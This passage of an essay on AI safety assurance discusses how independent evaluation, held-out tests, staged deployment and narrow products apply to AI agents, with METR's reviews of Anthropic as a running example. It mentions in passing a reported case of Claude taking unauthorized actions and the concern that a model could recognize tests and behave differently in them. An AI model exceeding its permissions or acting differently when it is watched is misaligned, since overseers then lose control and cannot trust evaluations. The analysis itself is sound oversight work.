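Independent evaluation carries over well if the evaluators can see enough. Outsiders could test AlphaChip on public designs but never on Google's own chips, and METR has faced a similar obstacle. Its October review relied entirely on the internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing. METR had much more access for a separate study. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help competitors, but the redactions leave readers unable to check much of the basis for METR's conclusions.

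*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people are too close to Anthropic's, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its willingness to publish disagreements with Anthropic is decent evidence that it doesn't approve the company's work automatically, but it can only publish its views and has no authority comparable to an aviation regulator's power to ground aircraft.

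The held-out tests used for narrow optimizers partly work for agents too. Google tried its scheduling formula on workloads that the search had not used, and this worked because future workloads resembled past ones. Evaluators of an agent also need tests that the agent can't distinguish from real use, drawn from a range of tasks that nobody can list in full. Anthropic has sensibly added the conditions of its incidents to its testing before release, but if a developer keeps adjusting training until a model passes a test, that test is no longer independent evidence. Anthropic says that building evaluations that represent how a model will behave in deployment is an open research problem.

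Staged deployment also carries over, and AI companies already use it. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have released models to selected partners first, slowed some releases and paused some training. Evidence from real use is valuable because there is no simulation for the model to recognize. For example, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, cites weeks of public use without major incidents as one source of confidence. Staged deployment is best at finding failures that are common and reversible. A failure that happens once in ten million tasks will probably not appear among the first 100,000, and a small first stage is no protection if a single failure can do irreparable damage.

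Other practices don't carry over to agents. An agent has no equivalent of the splitter's 1,800 numbers, because its response depends on everything it has read so far in a task. Even if the trained network is frozen, as the aviation guidance expects, new instructions or tools can still change its behaviour. The guidance's first step is to define the operating conditions, which is hardly possible for a product that people buy because it can do almost anything.

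### Keeping the product narrow

One reply is that people can get much of the benefit without deploying agents. Optimizers with fixed inputs and outputs have already produced better antennas, amplifiers and schedules. Even when an optimizer contains a powerful language model, what people deploy can be narrow. AlphaEvolve's search used such a model, but Google put only a one-line formula into its data centres. If the model had an undetected fault, little of it could pass into the formula. The same is true of a machine-checked proof or a printed metal pattern.

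This argument is strong wherever a good evaluator exists, though the search still needs isolation because its candidates may be programs that run on real computers. It is weaker for work such as running a project or answering customers, where people want the system to act and there is no finished object to check.

The usual objection to building only narrow tools is competition, which was Branwen's reason for expecting tools to become agents. Flint similarly predicted that economic incentives would tempt people to deploy artifacts they had no grounds to trust. Companies that worry about the risks face this pressure too. In a reply to critics reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the company's efforts to raise safety standards across the industry are "hugely more effective" if it is at the frontier. By that reasoning,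 a company that built only narrow tools would lose much of its influence over those that didn't.

Amodei may be right about influence, but his argument gives every developer a reason to keep going, whether or not the result is safe. Aircraft makers also compete fiercely, but none of them gains by skipping certification, because the rules bind its competitors too. Anthropic says it supports a coordinated and verifiable approach to pacing AI development, which would remove some of the competitive disadvantage of caution if other developers had to follow it.
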